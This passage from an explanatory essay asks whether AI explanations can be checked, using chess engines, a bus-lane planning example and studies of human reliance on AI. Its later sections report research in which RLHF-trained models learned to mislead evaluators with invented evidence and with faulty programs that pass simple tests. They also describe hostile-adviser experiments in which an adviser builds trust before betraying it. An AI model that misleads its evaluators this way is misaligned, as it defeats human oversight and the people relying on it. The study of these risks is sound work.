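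When o3 was the solver, the same descriptions kept nearly all their value, with gains of 24.2 and 23.2 points. The students may have had trouble using the information about other replies, which the text often included. The book's solutions were shorter and stuck to the main idea. o3 may also have worked out the side lines itself. Either way, a language model is a poor substitute for a student for testing whether an explanation is useful.

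A description can be useful without being true. In one puzzle, the right move was to capture a knight with the queen. o3's description gave this move but called the knight a pawn. A student who followed it would still have played correctly, and the description would have counted as a success.

The explanations in this test seem to help mostly because they contain the moves. On another 100 puzzles, Cui and colleagues gave o3 only the names of the relevant ideas, such as "fork" or "king safety", and its score barely changed, from 62.2% to 61.1%. It scored 85.1% when given the engine's moves as a plain list and 81.3% when given a written description of those moves. The names of the ideas did help a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, raising its score from 19.5% to 32.0%, but the list of moves raised it to 60.2%.

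This fits a result from Press and Golubev, who adapted the same way of writing descriptions to their own test. With Fable 5 as the writer, the descriptions scored 2.4%, slightly below Fable 5's result without any engine moves. Instructions can help a player through one puzzle without containing any reason that applies elsewhere.

### Does the explanation fit the move?

If an explanation is about a particular move, a reader who sees the board should be able to guess that move when it is removed from the text. Parfenova tested this on 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose a move for each puzzle and explained it. Parfenova then removed the moves from the explanations and asked language models to guess them.

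When GPT-4.1-mini did the guessing, it recovered its own move 38% to 40% of the time, depending on the style of explanation, but named the puzzle's correct solution only 6% to 9% of the time. The explanations were therefore much better clues to the move the model had chosen than to the correct one.

Even 40% may overstate how good the explanations are, because GPT-4.1-mini was given the same board as before and could have arrived at the same move again without using the text. The controls used two other models on 50 of the puzzles. The table shows how often each one recovered GPT-4.1-mini's move on its first guess.

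| What the guessing model received | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Explanation only | 0% | 0% |
| Board and explanation, moves removed | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Board and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

With the moves removed, the explanation raised the score by at most a few points over the board alone, too little to rule out chance. The full explanation helped because it contained the answer. Even the small gain could come partly from leaked hints, because more than half of a sample of 60 explanations still mentioned promoting a pawn after the moves were removed. A stricter method that also removed these mentions gave similar results.

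The figures are low partly because these guessers are weak at chess. Given only the board, Llama produced a readable move about half the time and Qwen even less often. GPT-4.1-mini played little better, with legal moves in 42% to 59% of the puzzles and correct moves in 7% to 10%. The six models whose moves Parfenova compared date from 2024 and 2025. By comparison, Bhaskar and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, avoided a serious mistake on the first move in 82% of 1,000 tactical puzzles. An explanation from a model that can barely play may be empty because little reasoning went into the move. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with current models before applying its numbers to them.

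One of its findings is that expert terms made an explanation fit the chosen move better but gave almost no indication of whether the move was good. In pawn endings, GPT-4.1-mini's explanations often used terms suited to the position, such as "opposition" or "promotion". When they did, the guesser recovered the chosen move 55% of the time, compared with 26% otherwise. The chosen move was correct 14% of the time with such terms and 11% without. In rook endings, the moves were correct slightly less often when the explanation used suitable terms.

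### Does a stronger player give better explanations?

QUEEN, the program in the opening example about pawn promotion, plays much better than the models Parfenova tested. Bhaskar and colleagues first taught it to read a chess network's internal signals by having it answer questions about the board, such as which pieces stand on a given row. They then trained it on several thousand explanations from GPT-5.6 Sol to teach it the format.

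The main training repeats a cycle. QUEEN explains a position and names three promising moves. It then explains the position after each move, and Stockfish checks the moves QUEEN recommends there. If one is a serious mistake, the cycle restarts from that position, because QUEEN evidently has something to learn there. Otherwise, another language model merges the three explanations into one for the original position. The researchers train QUEEN on the merged explanation only if Stockfish rates its main line above QUEEN's earlier one.

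Seven rounds raised its estimated rating from 1782 to 2697 on the Lichess scale, close to the typical grandmaster's 2730. Each estimate comes from 32 games, and the estimate fell after one of the rounds.

The table compares QUEEN with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two OpenAI models. The two middle columns are based on 1,000 positions from human games. A mistake is a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. The last column shows how correctly each model's explanations used chess ideas, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol on a scale from 1 to 5.

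| Model | Rating | First move not a mistake | No mistake in main line | Use of chess ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 97.1% | 66.6% | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 63.0% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 61.5% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 73.6% | 47.1% | 2.94 |

QUEEN chooses the best moves but has the lowest score for its ideas. On the rating scale, 2 means the ideas are mostly false, and 3 means they are generally correct but contain serious errors. A sample explanation from QUEEN contains the false claim that a black knight on f8 is still on its starting square. Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

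Such errors survive training because Stockfish checks QUEEN's moves and evaluations but not its statements about, for example, a knight's starting square. The model that merges the explanations is instructed to add nothing of its own and to correct nothing, so a false remark can pass through every round. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method.

The main lines were also less reliable than the moves. QUEEN's first move was sound 97% of the time, but a third of its main lines contained a mistake. A reader who trusted a main line because its first move was good would often be misled about why that move was good.

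The last column is weaker evidence than the others because its ratings come from a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model was given Stockfish's three best lines, which helps with claims about moves. But those lines don't settle whether a knight has an outpost or a player has more space, so the model relied on its own chess knowledge to rate such claims. It also rated its own explanations and gave them the highest mark. Cui and colleagues mention earlier research in which language models preferred text written by language models, and a preference for its own work would go one step further. QUEEN's low mark is still believable, because errors like the one about f8 are easy to see.

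A company or government might face the same situation with an adviser trained on results. If the training checked only the adviser's recommendations, they could improve a great deal while the reasons given for them stayed as unreliable as before.

### Does any of this show faithfulness?

None of these scores measures whether an explanation matches what led a system to its move. The word "faithful" can cause confusion here, because Cui and colleagues apply it to any description from which a player can recover the engine's moves. A description that only lists the moves meets that standard perfectly, even though it doesn't explain how the engine found them.

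BinProp could give the same explanation for a different engine that preferred the same moves as Stockfish for different reasons. Press and Golubev cite work by McGrath and colleagues, who looked inside AlphaZero and found signals matching human ideas such as being ahead in material. This comes closer to showing why a program chose a move, though a program can contain a signal for an idea without using it to choose. Most of the patterns in the later stages of AlphaZero's network had no interpretation.

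Parfenova set out to study faithfulness, but she describes her tests as evidence about behaviour, with no direct access to the reasoning behind a move. One test shows that explanations can influence choices. She had Qwen2.5-32B rank every legal move in 50 puzzles, before and after reading an explanation taken from a different puzzle. With short explanations, the correct move was in its top three 42% of the time before and 26% after. But GPT-4.1-mini had written the explanations. A test of faithfulness would have to show that the reasons influenced the model that wrote them, while it was choosing a move.

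Bhaskar and colleagues worried that QUEEN might copy its internal chess network's top move and attach an explanation. They looked at 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, and QUEEN chose a different move from the network in 538. This makes simple copying unlikely, but it doesn't show that the written reasons produced QUEEN's choices, because QUEEN could have chosen its moves some other way and added the explanations afterwards.

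The order of the text is another reason for doubt. A language model writes from left to right, and in the sample explanation QUEEN gives its best move near the start, before it discusses the alternatives, so the discussion can't have influenced the choice. The discussion may still reflect QUEEN's training, which compared the results of several moves, but that is a weaker connection than a reader would assume.

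A more direct test would be to change the position and see whether the chosen move changes. Parfenova moved a king or a pawn in 25 puzzles and found that the chosen move changed in 96% of the variations. But she didn't choose the changes to match the reasons given, so the result shows only that the model responded to the board. Monroe and Chalmers came closer to a direct test when they removed the pawn that allowed the rook to be trapped, although their network had not stated any reason.

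A tester could do the same with a written explanation. QUEEN's sample recommends moving the queen to c2, partly because this prepares to connect White's rooks. The tester could remove one rook from each side, so that White no longer has two rooks to connect, and see whether QUEEN still moves the queen to c2 and what reason it gives.

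## Why can a real-world plan not be played out in the same way?

Taking a rook off each side of a chessboard takes seconds, and so does putting them back. The council has no such way to test its adviser's reason for the bus lanes. A playout relies on six conditions:

1. A fully known state. Everything that affects the result is on the board or in the record of the game.
2. Fixed rules. A bishop moves the same way today as it will next year.
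3. A free reset. The tester can set up the position again, and the last attempt leaves no trace on the next.
4. A quick ending. The game finishes, and on a computer it can finish within seconds.
5. An agreed score. Both players accept what counts as a win, a loss or a draw.
6. Access to both branches. The tester can follow the recommended move and its rival from the same position.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, argues in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that an AI system can practise a task if it can start new attempts, make a lot of them and receive a reward for good ones. These conditions roughly match the reset, the quick ending and the score. An AI adviser has therefore probably had the least practice at the tasks where its advice is hardest to check.

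### The bus lanes, condition by condition

The city knows the width of its road and how many vehicles use it, but not how many drivers could take the bus, how many have a child to drop off on the way, or what the bus company intends to charge next year. Some of this information doesn't exist yet, because many drivers won't decide what to do until they have sat in the new traffic for a few weeks.

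No rule fixes how many people will switch to a bus that has become five minutes faster. Experience in other cities gives a rough idea, but the number can change when fuel prices fall or more people work from home. People also react to the plan itself. For example, drivers find a short cut through side streets, and shopkeepers campaign to get their parking back.

The council can remove the lanes, but that won't return the city to its earlier state. Some people will have sold their cars, and some shops will have closed. Rittel and Webber (1973) argued in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* that nobody can build a motorway to see how it works and then easily correct it. They concluded that every attempt at such a problem counts, because it changes the conditions for the next one.

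The plan also has no clear end. The adviser predicted 25-minute journeys within a year, but after five years people may have chosen homes and jobs with the faster buses in mind. Rittel and Webber argue that there is no immediate or final test of a solution to a planning problem, because its consequences keep spreading and later harm can outweigh an early gain. One of their contrasting examples is a chess player trying to checkmate an opponent in five moves, where everyone can tell whether the player has succeeded.

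People also disagree about how to score a real-world plan. A plan that takes ten minutes off each bus passenger's journey and adds five to each driver's may lower the average journey time, but drivers needn't accept the average as the measure. Rittel and Webber say that policies can't be meaningfully correct or false, since a society with many groups has no undisputed public good. That is a fair description of the larger question of whether the city is better off, but it is too strong for the adviser's forecast of 25 minutes, which a traffic survey could prove wrong.

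### The branch nobody sees

The sixth condition, access to both branches, fails even if the city has perfect records and everyone agrees on the score. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out why. Take a single unit, such as a patient or a road. Let *Y*(1) be the result if the unit gets the treatment and *Y*(0) the result if it doesn't. The treatment effect is

$$Y(1) - Y(0)$$

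We can observe only one of these two values for any one unit. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In an example from van Buuren's *Problem of causal inference*, a patient called Joyce would live four more years with the standard treatment and one more year with a new operation, so the operation's effect on her is −3 years. If she has the standard treatment, her doctors see that she lives four more years, but they never learn how long she would have lived with the operation.

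A chess program gets both values. In the three-piece ending, after Black's king went to d7, White could win with Kf6 or let Black draw with Kd4. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, the effect of choosing Kf6 over Kd4 is ½. A tester can confirm this by playing out both moves from the same position.

If the city builds the lanes, it sees only *Y*(1). Suppose the average journey falls from 30 minutes last year to 25 this year. The effect of the lanes is the difference between 25 and *Y*(0), which is what the average would have been this year without them. If a large employer left the city centre in the meantime, *Y*(0) might be 23. The lanes would then have added two minutes to the average journey, even though the council could report a saving of five.

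Holland describes several ways to get round the missing value, all of which need assumptions. One is to try both options in turn on the same unit, as people do with a light switch. This works if the response doesn't depend on when the test happens and the earlier trial leaves no lasting effect. Both conditions normally hold for a light switch (though a light that has been flickering by itself would raise doubts), but neither holds for a road.

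Another way is to compare two cases that are alike in everything that matters. The city could look for a similar road without bus lanes, but a nearby road may fill up with drivers avoiding the first one, and a road in another city will have different buses and commuters.

A third approach is to compare many roads with and without lanes, but this can mislead because cities choose where to put the lanes. Suppose the lanes take three minutes off journeys wherever they open, and cities build them on their slowest roads. Journeys on those roads would have averaged 35 minutes and now average 32, while journeys on the roads without lanes average 28. The lanes appear to add four minutes because the roads that got them were already seven minutes slower. Choosing the roads at random would tend to remove that difference, provided there were enough of them.

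Random choice gives only an average effect, though. If the lanes save six minutes on half the roads and add four on the other half, the average saving is one minute, which is wrong for every road. Holland warns that when effects vary this much, the average may be irrelevant to the one unit somebody cares about, however carefully researchers estimate it.

The adviser's reason for the lanes, that drivers would switch to buses, has to be tested separately from whether the lanes work. This test needs one more version of the city, in which the lanes open but no driver can switch. If journeys became just as short there, the reason would be false. A chess tester does the equivalent by giving White the move to take away the opposition.

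### 194 trials

Luck adds a further difficulty. Suppose bus-lane schemes are known to succeed half the time, and an adviser has a new design that succeeds 60% of the time. Researchers who want to show that the design beats 50% usually set two requirements. If the true rate is 50%, the test should report a difference no more than 5% of the time (the 5% level). If the true rate is 60%, the test should detect the difference 80% of the time (80% power). The usual approximation for the number of independent trials is

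$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

1.96 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard errors that correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. If researchers also have to measure the old design's success rate, they need about 390 trials of each design.

With enough processors, an engine can play 194 games at once. A city that opens five bus corridors a decade would need almost 400 years to open that many, and a national policy is tried only once. Pooling results from many cities would help less than the same number of independent trials, because corridors that open in the same year are affected by the same fuel prices and the same recession.

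People are bad at guessing how large a sample a study needs. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes an early experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman asked experienced researchers, including two who had written statistics textbooks, to choose sample sizes for realistic studies. The researchers knew the rules but chose badly when they relied on intuition.

### When does experience teach good judgement?

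A planner who has worked on thirty corridors may still have a feel for what works. Kahneman and Klein wrote a paper on whether to trust this kind of intuition. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others who make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

They agreed that skilled intuition needs reliable cues and enough practice with feedback to learn them. Experienced nurses can sense that a newborn has a dangerous infection before blood tests show it, because the infection has early signs and the nurses have seen many sick infants. A trader's feeling about a share deserves less trust, because if public information reliably predicted the price, the price would already reflect it.

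Chance alone doesn't prevent learning. Poker involves a lot of luck, but Kahneman and Klein still count it as an environment with reliable cues, and a regular player sees thousands of hands. The planner has seen only thirty corridors and doesn't know what would have happened on any of them without the lanes.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and he was always right because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next. Each correct prediction would have made him more confident in his method.

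Hogarth and colleagues call a learning environment kind if its feedback is accurate, plentiful and tied to the right action, and wicked if the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. One of their examples is a manager who hires only people with high test scores and so never finds out how the others would have done. If the people he hires also get excellent mentors, their success will make the test look more accurate than it is.

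A council may add extra buses to the roads it has chosen for bus lanes, then credit the lanes for improvements that the extra buses may have caused. An AI adviser that learned from published transport plans can also misjudge what works if cities write up their successes and leave out their failures. More plans of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because the failures would still be missing.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

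Once the lanes are open, the council will have one result, and people tend to read too much into one result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with their outcomes. The students rated the same decision more highly when it had turned out well, although they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had.

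That study was small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated one of its experiments with 692 people. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Each participant read that either the man or his doctor had decided to go ahead, and that the operation had either succeeded or failed. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the decision 1.78 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed.

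Among the few dozen participants who said the outcome should not affect the rating, the averages were still 1.71 and 0.96. No group rated the decision without hearing the outcome, so the experiment can't show whether success raises the rating, failure lowers it, or both.

A good result is usually only weak evidence for a plan. Suppose the council thinks its design's success rate is equally likely to be 60% or 50%. After one success, the probability that the rate is 60% rises from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%.

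The result is even weaker evidence for the adviser's reason, since journey times could fall to 25 minutes even if hardly any drivers switched. To test the reason, the council would have to count the passengers who used to drive.

People can limit outcome bias by writing down their reasons, and how confident they are in them, before they know the result. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, took this advice from a book by Annie Duke, a former professional poker player, and applied it to AI agents facing criticism. In one test with reviews of computer code, five of Google's Gemini models spoiled between 9% and 28% of correct work after a mistaken complaint. When the models had recorded their claims, checks and confidence beforehand, they spoiled at most 0.2%. Making the record after reading the complaint helped very little. A council that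 writes down how many drivers it expects to switch will find it harder to claim later that it expected something else, but it still won't know what would have happened on the road without the lanes.

### Is the contrast too sharp?

The difference between games and real-world plans may be smaller than this suggests. Stockfish misjudged a blocked position for over 100 moves, and KataGo rated as safe groups of stones that a weak player could capture. Parts of the reason for the bus lane are also easy to check. For example, timing buses would show whether they run faster in their own lane. Large effects take few trials to detect. If a design succeeded 95% of the time, nine trials would usually be enough to tell it from one that succeeds half the time.

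The objection is right that the six conditions are matters of degree. Many real tasks meet some of the conditions, so tasks can be roughly ranked by how fully they meet them.

| Task | Known state | Fixed rules | Free reset | Quick ending | Agreed score | Both branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess move | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code with tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
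| Engineering design in a simulator | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Drug in a randomised trial | Partly | Mostly | No | Partly | Mostly | On average |
| Bus lanes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Company merger | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Foreign policy | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Of real-world tasks, programming is the most like chess, because a programmer can run the old and new versions on the same input, see which tests fail and start again. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), how well AI does at a programming task depends more on whether the result can be checked than on how hard the task is. Where there is no mechanical check, errors produce no warning. A program's documentation, for example, can read well and be wrong.

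The score for code is only as good as the tests. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) offers a rough standard for a well-specified task. If two experts read the description and each write a program to check the answers, any answer that passes one program should pass the other. "Sort these names alphabetically" meets this standard, but two experts would write very different programs to check "make the city better off."

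Outside code and mathematics, automatic checks exist but often have little to check. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) found such checks in every field it examined. But most public comments on proposed rules cite no legal authority for a program to look up, and most press releases contain no figure that a company's official filings can confirm.

Engineers can compare two designs from the same starting point, but they can check only a limited number. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) notes that the solvers need a lot of computation and the simulators are slow. The paper ranks health care as harder still, because checks there must cover safety and open-ended questions of judgement.

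Researchers running a drug trial cannot return a patient who has died or recovered to their starting condition. But they can get a good estimate of the drug's average effect by enrolling many patients, assigning them to treatments at random, and choosing the measure of success in advance. For a stable long-term condition, a patient can sometimes alternate between the drug and a placebo, much as Holland's light switch can be turned on and off. However, a trial that compares a drug with a placebo mainly tests whether the drug works, so the drug can pass even if the accepted explanation of how it works is wrong.

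Profits and share prices partly measure a merger's success, but they take years to settle, rivals respond in the meantime, and nobody sees how the two companies would have done apart. The available examples are also a poor guide. Hogarth and colleagues point out that journalists look for the secret of success by studying only successful businesses. Kahneman and Klein add that many of the celebrated decisions leaders made on gut feeling owe more to luck than to genius.

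In foreign policy, governments deliberately hide information from each other. Suppose a country threatens to retaliate if its neighbour attacks, and the neighbour doesn't attack. A minister says the threat worked. But there would also have been peace if the neighbour had never planned an attack, and the people who know whether it did have good reasons to keep quiet.

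## What do explanations do for people who cannot check them?

The council can't play out its road plan in advance, but it can read the adviser's paragraph about drivers switching to buses. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that such an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader check whether the advice is correct. By this account, an explanation can be clear, convincing and even true to the adviser's actual reasoning, and still not help anyone decide.

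### Mazes and certificates

Their main example is a maze, where an AI tells a person whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit. If it answers only "yes", she has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the route, she can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. She accepts the routes that work and solves a maze herself only when the AI's route is wrong.

Suppose the AI is right with probability *a* and the person with probability *h*. If she can always tell when the AI is right, and otherwise solves the problem alone, the pair's accuracy is

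$$a + (1-a)h$$

An AI that is right only 10% of the time can still help people if its mistakes are easy to see. In Fok and Weld's hypothetical example, such an AI raises the accuracy of someone who scores 80% alone to 82%, and of someone who scores 50% alone to 55%.

They compare the drawn route to a certificate, which in computer science is extra information that makes an answer quick to check. For example, the problem might be to decide whether three colours are enough to colour 30 points, with 70 lines between them, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. There are 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, ways to colour the points, but someone who receives a finished colouring only has to look at each line once.

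This advantage is easily lost, even in a maze. A route that runs through a wall proves that the AI made a mistake, but not that the maze has no way out. One drawn route is also little help in judging which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld predict that people would do better if they saw the shortest route to every exit, but people would still have to trust that each route was the shortest.

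Like the question about the nearest exit, the council's question is whether one option, bus lanes, is better than the alternatives. Nobody can check the answer by tracing a line, either, because the result depends on choices that drivers haven't made yet.

To support their theory, Fok and Weld collected results on 29 tasks from 25 papers. They recorded whether the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer and whether the two together did better than either alone.

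| Explanation allows verification | Pair beats both person and AI | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 | Predicting reoffending, income or share prices |
| No | Unclear | 3 | Judging whether a review is positive, logic questions, sorting images |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | Mazes, trivia, questions about long texts |

Most explanations in the first row list or highlight the facts that most influenced the AI's answer. In the three unclear cases, the person and the AI together did better than either alone, but so did pairs in which the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The explanations may therefore have added nothing.

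The table makes the theory plausible but doesn't really test it. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were published. The tasks also differ in other ways. For example, a maze has a definite answer, while nobody can know for certain whether a defendant will reoffend.

Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability when someone has a single decision to make. People often reach an answer by intuition and construct the argument afterwards, which doesn't matter if the argument can be checked. They accept that faithful explanations may help a person learn over time what an AI is good at.

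### What later trials found

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, put people in a position much like the council's. They gave school leavers mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. The study had five groups of 25 people.

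| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| A case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| A case for and a case against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The one-sided case made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers. Yet overall accuracy rose slightly in every group that saw an explanation. This counts against Fok and Weld's argument if the participants couldn't verify anything, but perhaps they could check a few steps.

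Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning increases false trust, but their figures hardly support this, since people accepted 54.0% of wrong answers with the reasoning and 54.2% without it. Hearing both sides looks promising, but the gap between 58.0% and 46.9% could be chance. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the gap is about one and a half standard errors.

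Participants said that 83% of the one-sided cases helped to show how the AI reached its answer, even though a different model had written those cases afterwards. For the reasoning that the AI itself had written before answering, the figure was 56.5%. People's sense that they have followed a system's thinking is evidently a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful to it.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 308 people answered difficult yes-or-no trivia questions with an AI's help. Without an explanation, people agreed with 78.2% of the AI's wrong answers. An explanation raised this to 82.8%, while links to sources lowered it to 68.2%. With both, people agreed with 76.9%, so the explanation cancelled most of the benefit of the links. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked a link.

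People can tell a model's correct suggestions from its wrong ones to some extent. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants worked on 122 questions, of which the model got 46 right. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

The best support for Fok and Weld is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which people and an AI each checked the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote of people judged 80.6% correctly. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people judged the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident and the AI judged the rest. It reached 91.3% when those people also saw search results and quotations that the AI had found, but not its verdict. When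 they saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence as well, they relied on the AI too much.

A quotation from a reliable source helps in the same way as the line through the maze, because the reader can check the claim against it. But as people gained practice, the evidence stopped improving their accuracy, and the AI's opinions began to reduce it.

Explanations also add little for people who can already do the work. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

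People are sometimes right to follow advice they haven't checked. Fok and Weld describe a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. She should follow the AI when she is unsure, although she will occasionally accept an error. The AI's record justifies following it, as a chess engine's does, whether or not the AI explains its answer.

### When training rewards approval

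Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shapes much of how language models respond. People rate a model's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Being correct is a good way to score well when raters can check the answers, but when they can't, a wrong answer with a persuasive argument may score just as well as a right one, and training will make such answers more common.

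Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set out to show this happening by accident. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs, then gave human evaluators three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Evaluators approved more of the models' output after training, but it was hardly any more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the story task and from 46.7% to 70.2% in the other, and the share of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models had learned to cite selected or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

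*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reviews the code and reports serious faults in the story experiment. The training software had cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model never received the story. In their rerun of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

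Chandna and colleagues then repeated one version of the story task with full stories and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%, and higher reward no longer came with less accurate answers. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, and they don't dispute that training on approval can, in principle, encourage misleading answers.

Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training on questions that have an answer in the text. But the faulty setup looks rather like training an adviser on plans. The model lacked the facts that would settle the question, and the reward model could judge an argument only by how good it sounded. A council has much the same problem when it rates proposals for unbuilt roads. However, when Chandna and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 the shortened stories, its accuracy stayed near chance but didn't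 fall, so the effect doesn't always occur.

Studies of other models suggest the same, but not conclusively. Zhu and colleagues followed an open model, Tulu 3.1, through its training and asked other language models to judge its answers to school arithmetic problems. Some wrong answers fooled a judge that saw only the answer. Judges that also read the explanation caught 71.7% of these before the model was trained on people's preferences, and 60.2% afterwards.

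They also compared seven models, including Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that explanations from the more accurate ones tended to be less helpful for telling right answers from wrong ones, perhaps partly because better models make only subtler mistakes. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. In one of its tests, on shopping advice, RLHF also made empty rhetoric, evasive wording, unverified claims and misleading half-truths more common. The models in all these experiments date from 2025 or earlier.

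### Advisers who want you to lose

An adviser that is trying to mislead people is a harder case than one that misleads them as a side effect of having learned to please. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposed studying this case with four chess programs (a player, an opponent, a friendly adviser and a hostile one). Both advisers would be much stronger than the player, who would get one of them at random and know the odds but not which it was. To see whether the player was listening, the experimenters would have it choose a move before hearing the advice, then let it keep that move or switch. They would also look for the probability of a friendly adviser below which the player ignored all advice. A threshold of 40% would be a worse result than one of 20%.

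Miller and colleagues use a game with doors to show why good advice may not earn trust. A player opens two doors in turn, each suggested by an adviser who knows what is behind them. One door hides a large prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly adviser can prove it is friendly by pointing to the large prize first, because a hostile one would never reveal it.

Suppose one of the doors hides a trap that goes off only if the player opens that door second. The large prize is worth 10, the small one is worth 2, and the trap subtracts 100. A hostile adviser will direct the player to the large prize first so that she trusts the second suggestion. She should therefore follow that suggestion only if she is at least about 98% sure that the adviser is friendly. Otherwise, she should open a different door that is almost certainly empty. A council whose adviser has been right about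 bus timetables should be similarly careful about a plan to rebuild the city centre.

In 2023 a forum user called Zane tried something similar with people, under the name *Deception Chess*. A weak player faced a chess program while three stronger players advised him by text. One adviser was honest and the other two were trying to make him lose. He had no engine to check their advice.

The player in the first game, Alex, won after about two and a half hours. He then guessed with 70% confidence that the honest adviser was Aphyer, who was in fact one of the liars. Aphyer had planned to build trust with good advice and betray Alex later, but Alex's opponent collapsed first.

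On move 21 the honest adviser recommended an active queen move. Aphyer, a dishonest adviser who was trying to make Alex lose, also thought this was the best move, so he invented a worry that the queen might get trapped. Alex chose a quieter move. An engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped and that the quieter move was best, so Aphyer's invented reason had helped Alex. Nine moves later Alex turned down a good sacrifice that the honest adviser recommended, because it looked suspicious.

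Max, who was new to chess, lost the second game, although by the end he was sure that one of his advisers was lying and correctly picked the other liar when he heard that there were two. Short of time, he followed a liar's advice to capture a rook, despite the honest adviser's protest that it was a terrible blunder. White then took his queen. Max had also been confused about chess notation.

Zane never organised a third game. One win in two games is compatible with almost any true success rate (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%). Nobody played the same opponents without advisers, so the advice may not have decided the first game. Alex reported that he found it much easier to judge the suggested moves than to think of good ones himself. That is encouraging, but his advisers were only moderately better than he was, and in chess he could at least look a move or two ahead.

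### Checking the conclusion and checking the parts

Fok and Weld's theory is about whether a person can verify the answer. An explanation can also help someone who can't, because she can test its statements one at a time.

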